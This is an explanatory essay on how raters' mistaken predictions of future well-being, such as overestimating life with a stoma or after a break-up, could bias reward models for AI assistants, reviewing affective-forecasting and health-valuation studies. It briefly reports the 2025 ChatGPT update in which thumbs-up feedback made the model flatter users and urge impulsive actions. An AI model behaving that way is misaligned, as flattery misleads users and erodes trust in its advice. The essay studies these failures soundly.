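# How raters' mistaken predictions about future well-being affect the training of AI assistants

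## What a rating of health or life advice asks the rater to predict

Developers tune AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's judgements of which replies are better. Many of those replies concern illness or a personal decision. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked for guidance on what to do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of those requests, work 26%, relationships 12% and money 11%.

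The quality of health or life advice depends largely on what happens over the following months or years, but a rater usually judges it within minutes. The rater is therefore predicting someone's future, including how that person will feel. If raters get such predictions wrong, and mostly in the same direction, training could pass their mistake on to the assistants.

### How ratings become training

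An AI assistant starts as a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to continue any passage. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company turns such a model into ChatGPT by first training it on ideal replies written by people or earlier models. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

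No company can have a person score every reply in that loop, so developers automate the scoring. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt or score a single one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then tune the assistant to produce replies with high predicted scores. The records of the raters' choices are called preference data, and the tuning is called preference tuning. Some methods skip the reward model and tune the assistant directly on the comparisons.

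A reward model trained on raters' preferences has no information about what later happened to anyone. A rater may prefer a reply because it is accurate, because it is warm, or because of how they expect the patient to fare over the next ten years, but the training data records only which reply they preferred. The reward model then generalizes from these preferences to questions that no rater saw.

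### Who the raters are

The most familiar raters are people, often paid annotators, who work through a queue of prompts. Anthropic describes human reviewers who evaluate several replies to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

OpenAI relies heavily on physicians for health questions. Its test HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians helped build it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote rubrics, which are lists of what a good reply should contain or avoid. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company's physician network had reviewed more than 700,000 replies, and that the company was turning the physicians' comments into more rubrics.

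OpenAI mostly describes using the rubrics to measure models rather than train them. But *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) also describes the physician-led approach as "built directly into the model" behind OpenAI's health product, and a developer that chooses models by their scores will end up with models that score well. A rubric also applies the same prediction to many replies. If a physician wrote the criterion "warns that this operation will permanently lower quality of life", every reply graded against it would gain or lose points depending on whether it gave that warning.

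Tests such as HealthBench score the text of replies. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 did at least as well on HealthBench as physicians writing their own answers, but OpenAI cautioned that doctors do not typically write chat-style replies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI reports that in a later comparison covering 3,500 replies, physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant above human colleagues who had unlimited time and internet access. One of the qualities they judged was helpfulness for health decisions, which can be confirmed only by what happens after a decision.

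Developers of the best-known models now employ psychologists and psychiatrists to grade replies about mental health on a numerical scale, according to Stanford University (2026). More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), some by rating replies for safety and others by writing ideal ones.

Users also act as raters when they press thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for training*. OpenAI added thumbs data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update. Unlike other raters, a user who rates health or life advice is predicting their own future well-being.

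Finally, AI models can do the rating instead of people. To improve Claude's replies about relationships, Anthropic had the model write two replies to each of a set of synthetic scenarios. A separate copy of Claude then graded them against the company's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. This may not remove human forecasts from the ratings, since the grading model learned from human writing and may reproduce people's usual expectations about break-ups and illness.

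Hardly any raters of health or life advice know how the person who received it fared. Anthropic notes that transcripts do not show how people acted on its guidance, and it proposes follow-up interviews. After a 2025 update made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily in its use of feedback.

### Four predictions inside one rating

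In a hypothetical case, a woman has cancer low in the rectum. Her surgeon recommends an operation that would leave a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Another treatment would avoid the stoma but carry a greater risk that the cancer returns. Her doctors estimate her chance of being alive in five years at 80% with the operation and 70% with the other treatment. She gives an assistant these figures and asks whether to have the operation.

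One reply repeats the figures, then dwells on the fact that she will have the bag every day for the rest of her life and that it will always affect how she dresses, travels and shares a bed. It says that ten percentage points of survival may not be worth that, and that she should press her doctors on the alternative. The other reply repeats the same figures and is frank about leaks and embarrassment in the early months. It then gives priority to the ten-point survival gain, adds that the stoma will probably take up less of her attention over time, and leans towards the operation. A rater has to pick one of these replies, and neither gets a medical figure wrong.

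Part of the choice depends on *what will happen*, such as whether the cancer returns, whether the wound heals, and how often the bag leaks. Physicians know the most about this, and a rater can check some of it against medical evidence.

The rater must also predict *what the user will do*. A one-sided reply does far more damage if the patient cancels her operation because of it than if she ignores it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists made this prediction explicitly when they scored AI replies on eight scales, one of which was the likelihood that someone would act on harmful content. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how often users act on advice. It reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing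 their health, career or relationships with the model GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people in the advice groups said that they had followed its advice, and the share stayed above 60% even where the stakes of the advice were high. These are self-reports from a general sample, and few of the decisions were as grave as the patient's, but a rater who assumes that users take AI advice lightly is probably wrong.

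The rater must also predict *how the user will feel*. A prediction of how oneself or someone else will feel after an event or in a condition is called an affective forecast. A rater who imagines the patient miserable with the bag will find the reply that dwells on it wise, while one who imagines her gardening and seeing friends will find that reply needlessly frightening. Most raters have never had a stoma, so they will have to imagine what having one is like.

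The rater also has to predict *how long* she will feel that way. A rater who correctly predicts a wretched first month can still misjudge the fifth year. Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect feelings. Duration matters a lot here because the first reply's whole argument is that the loss lasts. Feelings measured straight after a conversation are a poor guide to how long they will last. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had just discussed a personal problem reported slightly lower well-being than a control group who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up.

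Rating forms seldom separate these predictions. The psychiatrists' eight scales covered the severity and likelihood of possible harm, and qualities such as correctness, empathy and encouragement. None was for predicting how the person would feel a year later. If the psychiatrists did make such predictions, they are mixed into the other scores, and nobody can now separate them.

Raters have to make the same predictions when the advice isn't medical. Suppose a man asks whether to end a six-year relationship that has gone flat. One reply warns of a long period of loneliness and suggests counselling. The other predicts a hard few months and then relief. To choose between them, a rater has to guess whether the relationship would recover, whether the man will act on what he reads, how he will feel alone, and for how long. Under OpenAI's stated policy, ChatGPT should respond to "Should I break up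 with my boyfriend?" by asking questions and weighing pros and cons rather than giving a verdict (*What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). Raters still have to decide which list of pros and cons is better, though, and the lists can differ in how much space they give to loneliness.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) build a training method on the idea that a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on the rater's foresight. They argue that the usefulness of advice depends on its real-world consequences, while an immediate rating reflects only the consequences the rater expects. They worry that training will reward an assistant for raising false hopes, as when a shop's chatbot praises a television that lacks the feature the customer asked for. In the patient's case, by contrast, both replies could be entirely candid and the rater could still choose badly, because the rater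 had a false picture of life with a stoma before reading either reply.

### Noise, disagreement and shared error

Raters who judge the two replies will not all agree, and what a developer should do about it depends on why.

Some of the variation is noise. A tired annotator clicks the wrong button, or has no real opinion and picks an answer anyway. Averaging over more raters removes these errors if they are equally likely in either direction, but they aren't always. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing rating data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, which would be surprising if the inconsistency were purely random.

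Other variation is honest disagreement. Raters may interpret the instructions differently, taking "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical, or they may value different things. Jafari and colleagues gave three certified psychiatrists the same 360 AI replies on mental health, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Agreement was poor on all eight scales. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 when raters agree no better than chance, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another keeping the person engaged, and another cultural context. The researchers conclude that averaging such scores produces a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgement. But the study had only three raters,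 and the interviews cannot fully separate values from forecasts, because a psychiatrist who wants a firmer reply may simply expect the patient to react differently to it.

OpenAI reports a more favorable figure, with clinicians reaching the same verdict on sensitive replies 71–77% of the time. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI counted how often clinicians chose the same label, "desirable" or "undesirable", without correcting for chance. Two people choosing at random would match half the time.

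A shared error is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients rate their lives at 7 out of 10 on average two years after an operation, while raters expect an average of 4. Individual guesses vary, but adding more raters brings their average closer to 4, which makes the developer more confident in a wrong number. If raters with such low expectations tend to prefer the reply that dwells on permanent loss, most will choose it, and developers commonly train reward models to predict the majority choice.

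The usual quality checks do not detect these mistaken predictions. Raters who share a mistake will agree with each other, and high agreement is taken as a sign of good data. Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether a rater answers the same way on different days and under different wordings, and treating answers that pass as genuine preferences. A rater who firmly believes that a stoma ruins a life would pass. They acknowledge a similar limit, which is that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable.

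Telling a shared error from a difference in values requires knowing how things turned out. A patient who understands life with a stoma and would still accept a ten-point lower chance of survival to avoid it has made no mistake, and neither has a rater who sides with her for the same reason. But if raters prefer the first reply, then switch to the second after seeing how such patients fare, their earlier choice rested on a forecast. This is the reason for comparing an immediate rating, given before the consequences are known, with a hindsight rating, given after the rater has seen them or a simulation of them.

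### Three links to test

For raters' mistaken forecasts to distort an assistant, three things have to be true, and each could fail while the others hold.

Raters' predictions of later well-being bias training only if they are wrong in a consistent direction. If some raters are too gloomy about life with a stoma and equally many are too cheerful, their errors cancel out. The direction may also vary with the condition, so a finding about one illness or about break-ups may not apply to chronic pain.

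A rater's mistaken prediction affects training only if it changes which reply the rater prefers. Raters could be wrong about a patient's future but hardly use that prediction, because they choose replies by clarity, tone or medical accuracy. A physician following a rubric may have little room to apply their own prediction, unless the rubric already contains one.

For raters' mistaken predictions to affect an assistant, the trained model must inherit the error. Ratings are only one training signal among several, and the others can outweigh them. In OpenAI's early assessment of the April 2025 ChatGPT update, a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The model began to validate users' doubts and urge impulsive actions. That episode concerned agreeableness, so it shows that immediate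 approval can shift a model's behaviour, but not that affective forecasts do. A model that writes gloomily about stomas may also have learned to do so from the text it was first trained on rather than from ratings. Only a comparison of the same model before and after preference tuning can distinguish these explanations.

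## Studies that record a prediction and then the later feeling

Psychologists test people's predictions of their feelings by comparing them with what people later report. Usually, participants imagine an event, such as their preferred candidate losing an election, and rate how happy they will be at a stated time afterwards. When that time comes after the actual event, the same people rate how happy they are. The difference between the two ratings is the forecasting error. When too few participants are likely to experience the event, researchers compare one group's predictions with reports from another group that has already experienced it.

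None of the studies below involved AI, and most of the participants were students predicting their own feelings. These studies are still the most direct evidence on whether such predictions err in a consistent direction.

### Break-ups, tenure and a lost election

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports three field studies on which much later research builds. All three measured general happiness on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy). In the first, 194 students who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and the researchers compared their answers with those of classmates who had broken up. In the second, 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted their happiness over the ten years after winning or failing to win tenure, a permanent post. The researchers compared these predictions with the happiness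 of former assistant professors from the same departments. In the third, the researchers questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later.

| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness | People reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up, within two months | 3.89 | 5.42 | 36 |
| New relationship, within six months | 5.79 | 5.91 | 57 |
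| Refused tenure, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Refused tenure, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |
| Won tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| Candidate lost, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 | 15 |
| Candidate won, one month on | 4.90 | 4.40 | 10 |

The students expected a break-up to lower their happiness by well over a point. Those who had recently been through one were about as happy as those who never had, whose average was 5.27. The professors overestimated how much being denied tenure would lower their happiness in the first five years, but their predictions for the next five were about right.

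The samples are small, especially the group of seven people recently refused tenure. The break-up and tenure studies also compare one group's predictions with another group's reports. Students who have been through break-ups may be the ones who mind them least, and the professors who most dreaded a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid it. The election study avoids this problem because the same voters predicted their feelings and later reported them, and their predictions showed the same error.

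Across the three studies, people overestimated the effect of bad events much more than that of good ones. The average effect size, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones. If raters share this pattern, then a rater comparing replies to the man in the flat six-year relationship, for example, would overestimate the misery of leaving, judge the pleasure of a later relationship about right, and so tend to favour the reply that tells him to stay.

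### Why the predictions overshoot

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes and focus on immune neglect, which is people's failure to foresee how they will cope with and reinterpret bad events. The losing voters showed a hint of it. A month after the election, they rated the winner, George W. Bush, at 3.60 out of 7 as a future governor, up from 2.93 before the vote, although he had not yet taken office and they had not expected to change their minds.

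In the laboratory, the researchers then gave students bad news that was either easy or hard to explain away. They told the students that either a computer program or two experienced clinicians had judged them to have the most mundane of three personality types. Five minutes later, students with a high opinion of themselves averaged 5.31 out of 7 for happiness after the computer's verdict and 3.80 after the clinicians'. Other students, who only predicted their reaction, did not expect to feel any better after the computer's verdict than after the clinicians'. Some of these groups had only five members.

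Another experiment used a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated in a collapsed playpen. Students who read a summary expected the full story to raise their fear and worry by more than 2 points on a nine-point scale, whether or not the babysitter and parents were to blame. Among those who read the full story, fear and worry rose by 0.12 points when there was someone to blame and by 1.34 when there was not. Gilbert and colleagues reason that blaming someone restores the sense that the world is fair and controllable. But in the version with negligent adults, the baby was also severely brain-damaged and had only two or three years to live, which may have affected readers independently of blame.

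If people cannot tell which bad events they will easily come to terms with, a developer could not correct raters' forecasts of well-being by raising them all by the same amount, because the error would be large for some events and small for others.

Another cause is focalism, or thinking only of the event in question and forgetting what else will be happening. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine a big win and forget the deadlines, car repairs and family visits that will also occupy them that week.

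In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) tested this on fans at two universities in Virginia. In the first study, 88 fans predicted their happiness on the days after a game between the two teams. About half first filled in a "diary" for one of those days, estimating the hours they would spend on ten ordinary activities and what they would be doing in each hour. This group expected to be less affected by the result, and to think about it less, than the other fans did. In a later season, the researchers asked fans about their happiness on the Monday or Tuesday after each game. The fans were no happier after a win than after a loss. When some of them listed what had been on their minds that day, only 3 of 283 answers mentioned the game.

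Only 27 fans both made predictions and reported their happiness after the same game, which their team won. On a nine-point scale, those who had not done the diary exercise expected to be 1.43 points above their usual happiness the next day, but were 0.14 below it. Those who had done the exercise expected to be 0.08 above and were 0.54 below. The average error was about 1.6 points without the exercise and 0.6 with it, but with so few people, this is weak evidence that the exercise improved accuracy.

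A rater who reads the question about the stoma is in much the same position as a fan without the diary. The prompt describes an operation and a bag but doesn't mention the woman's job, friends or garden, so the rater would have to imagine them.

### Ten weeks after a break-up

Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting distress following romantic breakup*, improved on the earlier break-up study by following the same people throughout. They recruited 69 first-year students in relationships. Every two weeks, the students predicted how distressed they would be at several later dates if the relationship ended within the next fortnight. Over six months, 26 of them broke up. The researchers compared each student's last prediction before the break-up with the distress the student later reported over ten weeks.

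On a seven-point scale, predicted distress was 0.79 points too high when the students first reported the break-up, and still 0.64 points too high ten weeks later. The students had overestimated how bad they would feel at the start, but they were roughly right about how fast their distress would fall. The error was larger among students who were more in love, who thought a new relationship unlikely, or who had played less of a part in ending the old one.

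Gilbert and colleagues, by contrast, thought that people judge the strength of a feeling fairly well but misjudge how long it lasts. The difference matters for advice because the two errors need different corrections. If Eastwick and colleagues are right, a rater needs a more accurate idea of the first weeks. But with 26 people, they could easily have missed a modest error in predictions of how fast people recover, and they covered ten weeks, while much health advice concerns years.

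### The dispute over what people are predicting

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) accept in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people overestimate how much an event will change their mood in general, but they argue that the usual method exaggerates the error. A researcher asks participants to imagine an election defeat, then asks how happy they will be "in general". Having just pictured the defeat, participants take this to mean how happy they will be when they think about the defeat. After the election, the researcher asks how happy they are in general without mentioning the result, and they answer about their lives as a whole, so the two answers would differ even if everyone had perfect foresight.

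How people feel about an event can differ greatly from how they feel in general. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people recorded their emotions in electronic diaries a few months before and a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their day-to-day feelings were no different afterwards, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when researchers asked about the attacks themselves.

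Levine and colleagues questioned 394 students three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election. Some predicted how happy they would be in general if Barack Obama won, and others predicted how happy they would be about his win. The wording made almost no difference to their predictions. Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 out of 9 on the general question and 7.50 on the specific one.

After the vote, how closely students' ratings matched their predictions depended heavily on the wording of the question. Students who rated their happiness in general showed the usual error, and supporters of the losing candidate, John McCain, were far happier than they had predicted. Students who rated their happiness about the result had predicted it well, though Obama's supporters felt slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between prediction and report was 0.89 for feelings about the result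 and 0.30 for feelings in general. In a separate survey, at least three quarters of the students who answered a general question of this kind said they had taken it to be about the election.

The exam study is more informative because it changed how people understood the question. Students predicted how happy they would be in the week after getting a midterm grade, and most later got a lower grade than they expected. With the usual procedure, students with disappointing grades predicted a general happiness of 4.42 out of 9 and reported 6.36. Another group was first asked how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clear that the general question covered more than the grade. In this group, students with disappointing grades predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03. Clarifying the question removed about two thirds of the error. The remaining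 third suggests that people still overestimate the effect of a bad grade when they understand what they are predicting.

Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. They measured overestimation in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The average overestimate was 0.80 when researchers had asked about general feelings after a delay, 0.37 when they had asked about feelings towards the event after a delay, and 0.16 when they had asked about general feelings immediately. It was practically zero when they had asked about feelings towards the event immediately.

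Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies badly, miscoded some of them, and combined conditions designed to produce opposite effects. Including conditions meant to shrink the error, such as the diary exercise, makes the average error look small. When Wilson and Gilbert left out such conditions, the overestimate for delayed questions about the event rose from 0.37 to 0.53. With their recoding, the figure for immediate questions about the event rose from zero to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. They also suggested that focalism could explain the exam result, because the extra questions might have reminded students of other things in their week besides the grade.

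Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied with new data. One disagreement was over whether a report still counts as immediate after a two-minute pause. People who read only a summary of another article about a child's death predicted distress of 4.92 out of 9. Those who read the article and answered immediately reported 4.33, which was not significantly lower. The average was 3.41 among readers who first answered two filler questions about the article, and 2.93 among those who first watched a neutral two-minute video. Even a short distraction was therefore enough to make the predictions appear much too high. On focalism, students who had answered the extra exam questions expected to think about their grade just as much as the other students expected to. Levine and colleagues add that the overestimate remains larger for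 general, delayed questions even if one accepts most of Wilson and Gilbert's recoding.

Levine and colleagues have the stronger argument about the experiments, which varied the question and held the event constant. The meta-analysis is much less reliable, because researchers asked about the event after a delay in only seven of its studies, and reasonable people coded several studies differently.

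Both sides of the dispute agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood, which is the error most relevant to health and life advice. A rater might know exactly how humiliating it is for a woman when her stoma bag leaks at a dinner, and still badly misjudge how much of her week she will spend thinking about the bag.

However, Levine and colleagues argue that the worst moments are a legitimate basis for decisions. Bereaved parents may feel much as they did before on most days, but nobody would conclude that losing a child does little harm. So a rater who favours the reply that dwells on the worst moments may be giving those moments more weight than the average day, rather than making a forecasting error.

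### Getting the order right and the size wrong

Studies can measure absolute accuracy, which is how close the predicted level of feeling comes to the actual level, or relative accuracy, which is whether higher predictions go with higher feelings later. The difference matters because a rater who compares two replies doesn't need to predict anyone's exact level of happiness. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, give the example of someone whose positive feeling is usually 50 out of 100, who predicts 80 for an occasion and experiences 60. The prediction is 20 points too high, but the person is right that the occasion will be better than usual.

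In 2012 Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling re-examined past studies and found that forecasts tend to be inaccurate in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms. Even the relative accuracy was modest. Levine and colleagues give the average correlation between forecasts and later feelings as 0.28 across 16 studies, so the forecasts accounted for about 8% of the variation in those feelings.

When a rater's predictions are off by the same amount for every option, relative accuracy may be enough. Suppose a user asks which of two jobs to take, and a rater underestimates how happy each would make the user by 2 points. The errors cancel, so the rater still prefers the reply recommending the job that would make the user happier.

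These errors do not cancel when a reply weighs feelings against something else. In the stoma case, suppose the woman's chance of survival is 80% with the operation and 70% without it. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that her well-being if she lives would be 7.5 out of 10 with the stoma and 8 without it. Multiplying her chance of survival by her well-being gives 0.8 × 7.5 = 6.0 for the operation and 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 for the alternative. A rater who puts life with the stoma at 6 gets 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for the operation and prefers the wrong reply. This rater correctly expects a stoma to make life somewhat worse but overestimates how much worse.

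People can rank options in the wrong order when their prediction error is larger for one option than for another. This could easily happen if they overestimate the pain of losses more than the pleasure of gains, or the effect of dramatic events more than that of dull ones.

Moeck and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy in daily life. In their first study, 209 adults in Australia rated their feelings from 0 to 100 up to nine times a day for a week. Each evening they also recalled how they had felt that day and predicted how they would feel the next. They predicted their feelings for the whole week at the start and recalled them at the end. The table shows how far the predictions exceeded each kind of report.

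| Prediction | Compared with feelings reported in the moment | Compared with feelings remembered later |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feeling tomorrow | 3.3 too high | 2.1 too high |
| Negative feeling tomorrow | 5.7 too high | no clear error |
| Positive feeling next week | 3.3 too high | no clear error |
| Negative feeling next week | 16.0 too high | 8.1 too high |

Errors of a few points about tomorrow are unlikely to mislead anyone much. Participants overestimated next week's negative feelings by 16 points, which is a much larger error, especially since the average rating in the moment was only about 24. The researchers asked about the week as a whole and do not know whether participants based their predictions on one event, several events, or their general mood.

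The predictions had limited relative accuracy. When people predicted 10 points more negative feeling than was usual for them, they reported about 2.5 points more the next day. A rater with the same ability would often get the direction of a difference right but have little idea of its size.

In the second study, each morning for two weeks, 69 students and alumni of Stanford University named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel on a scale from 1 to 5. In the evening they reported how they had actually felt. They overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15, each about 4% of the scale. They overestimated boredom and anxiety the most, and showed no clear error for sadness or disgust. These errors are small, but the events were mostly mild, so the results are poor grounds for assuming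 that people are as accurate about a divorce or a permanent change in their health, where imagining a condition and living with it may differ much more.

### When the later report is wrong too

As the right-hand column of the table suggests, whether a forecast looks accurate can depend on when people report the feeling. People remembered more negative feeling than they had reported at the time. Their ratings averaged 23.7 out of 100 in the moment, 29.5 in evening summaries, and 31.6 in summaries of the whole week. The negative feeling they predicted for the next day was well above what they reported in the moment but matched what they remembered in the evening.

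Moeck and colleagues suggest that predictions and recollections agree because both draw on memory. They cite similar findings that people both expected and remembered stronger emotions during holidays than they felt at the time. Gilbert and colleagues similarly argue that living through an event will not correct people's mistaken expectations if they misremember how it made them feel.

A developer who checks advice by asking users how the past six months have been could therefore find that raters' forecasts seem very accurate, because the forecasts and the recollections contain the same mistake. It would be better to ask users several short questions during those months about how they feel at that moment. But remembered feelings still matter, because people live with their memories and use them to make later decisions.

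### When calm people underestimate

The errors so far have mostly been overestimates, but calm people often underestimate future craving, pain and fear. Psychologists call this an empathy gap. Eastwick and colleagues describe it as people's failure to adjust a forecast enough for the state they are in when they make it.

In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008), Michael Sayette, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked smokers to predict how much money they would want for delaying a cigarette at a later session, when they would be craving one. Smokers who weren't craving a cigarette when they made the prediction named too low a sum, while those who were already craving one did not underestimate. Pain has a similar effect on preferences. For *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (1984), Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked women about anaesthesia for childbirth.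 A month before labour, they tended to want to avoid it. During active labour they cared more about avoiding pain, and a month after the birth their earlier preference had returned.

Raters normally work in comfort, so they may undervalue replies that prepare a user for such states. When a user asks how to stop smoking, a calm rater may find a detailed plan for the worst hours of craving excessive and prefer a brisk reply about willpower. In the stoma case, the rater makes the opposite error and expects too much suffering. A general instruction to be more optimistic about people's resilience could therefore worsen raters' judgement of advice on addiction or pain.

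Moeck and colleagues describe a theory by Eva Buechel and colleagues about when people overestimate or underestimate their reaction to an event. People are most likely to overestimate their reaction when the event is probable, feels close, and is expected to have a large impact. The less an event has these features, the more likely they are to underestimate their reaction. Raters of health advice mostly read about events that are serious but are happening to a stranger, so it is unclear from the theory which way they will err.

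### Predicting how someone else will feel

Most of these studies asked people to predict their own feelings. Annotators and physicians have to predict a stranger's feelings, which researchers have studied much less.

The limited evidence suggests that people overestimate how much events affect others' feelings, as they do with their own. Monique Pollmann and Catrin Finkenauer reached this conclusion from three studies in *Empathic Forecasting* (2009). Levine and colleagues list overestimates of 0.81 to 1.11 standard deviations for these studies, but do not separate predictions for others from predictions for oneself. Gilbert and colleagues cite research showing that North Americans greatly overestimate how much distress women feel before menstruation. That error seems to come from a shared cultural belief, and such beliefs would make raters err in the same direction.

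People also project their current state onto others, so the empathy gap seems to affect judgements about strangers too. For *Social Projection of Transient Drive States* (2003), Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely than the others to say that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. In *The Illusion of Courage in Social Predictions* (2005), Van Boven, Loewenstein and David Dunning found that people overestimated how willing others would be to give an embarrassing public performance, because they underestimated the others' fear.

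None of these studies tested people who rate advice for a living. A physician who has seen many patients recover has information that a student imagining a stranger lacks. But physicians tend to see patients when something has gone wrong, and may seldom see how they feel on an ordinary day two years later. We therefore can't assume that professional raters share the students' errors in full, or that their training protects them.

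### Undecided people who tossed a coin

The forecasting studies show that people exaggerate the pain of some changes, but they don't show that avoiding those changes makes people worse off. Steven Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2021) comes closer to testing that. People who could not decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, tossed a virtual coin on a website, more than 20,000 times in all. One side meant making the change and the other meant leaving things as they were. Because the result was random, the people told to change and those told not to should have been alike in every other respect.

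In Levitt's study, people whose coin toss favored a change were much more likely to make one, and six months later they reported being happier than people whose toss went against it. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. If so, raters who habitually prefer "give it more time" to "it may be time to leave" could be training assistants to give some users worse advice.

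The result is about people so undecided that they were willing to consult a coin. It doesn't show that the average person in a relationship would be happier out of it, and it offers little guidance on medical treatment, where a wrong choice can be fatal. The happiness data are self-reported and come only from people who answered the follow-up surveys. Mistaken forecasts may not have caused the caution, since people also put off changes that take effort or would harm someone else. A rater applying the result to a particular reply would have to know whether the user was as evenly torn as the people who tossed the coin, and a single message asking for advice may not reveal that.

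## How people who imagine a condition and people who live with it judge it

Most forecasting studies concern events that people get over, such as a lost election or a bad grade. Users also ask AI assistants about conditions that last for decades, such as kidney failure or a stoma, and most raters have never had them. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked people with such conditions to rate how good or bad they are, and asked people without them to imagine having them and do the same. Patients usually give better ratings. This gap alone does not show that the people without the condition are wrong, because the two groups may use the same scale differently or have different things in mind, and the patients who answer may be the ones who are coping.

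### Putting a number on a state of health

A health-state value is a number that rates how good a state of health is, usually with 1 for full health and 0 for death. The simplest way to get one is a rating scale. *Experience-based health state valuation using the EQ VAS* (Teni, Burström and colleagues, 2023) describes the common version, in which people mark a line running from 0, the worst health they can imagine, to 100, the best. Critics object that people avoid the ends of the line and that marking it doesn't force them to give anything up.

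The time trade-off requires people to weigh length of life against health. A researcher asks someone to compare ten years in some state of health with a shorter time in full health, and varies the shorter time until the person finds the two equally good. If ten years on dialysis seem as good as 5.6 years in full health, that person values life on dialysis at 5.6 ÷ 10 = 0.56. Someone who considers them only as good as 3.9 healthy years values it at 0.39.

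The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. Respondents choose between staying in the state for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills. A person who would accept the treatment only if it had at least a 90% chance of success values the state at 0.9.

These methods give different numbers for the same condition. *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* gives average values for a colostomy (a stoma made from the large bowel) of 0.64 by rating scale, 0.79 by time trade-off and 0.86 by standard gamble. These differences are as large as most of the gaps between patients' values and other people's, so comparing the two groups is fair only if both used the same method.

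### How large the gap is

The best-known figures come from Sackett and Torrance's *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public* (1978). Dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people estimated it at 0.39. Churchill, Morgan and Torrance (1984) found a similar average of 0.57 among hospital dialysis patients, and 0.80 among kidney transplant patients, although individual scores varied widely. Sackett and Torrance also found that ratings depended on how long the condition lasted and on the label used to describe it, so healthy people's ratings may partly reflect the name of a disease.

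In *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?*, Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990) gave five groups the same description of life with a colostomy. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* reports that, by standard gamble, patients who had a colostomy after rectal cancer valued it at 0.915, while patients who had been treated for the same cancer with radiotherapy and had no colostomy valued it at 0.804.

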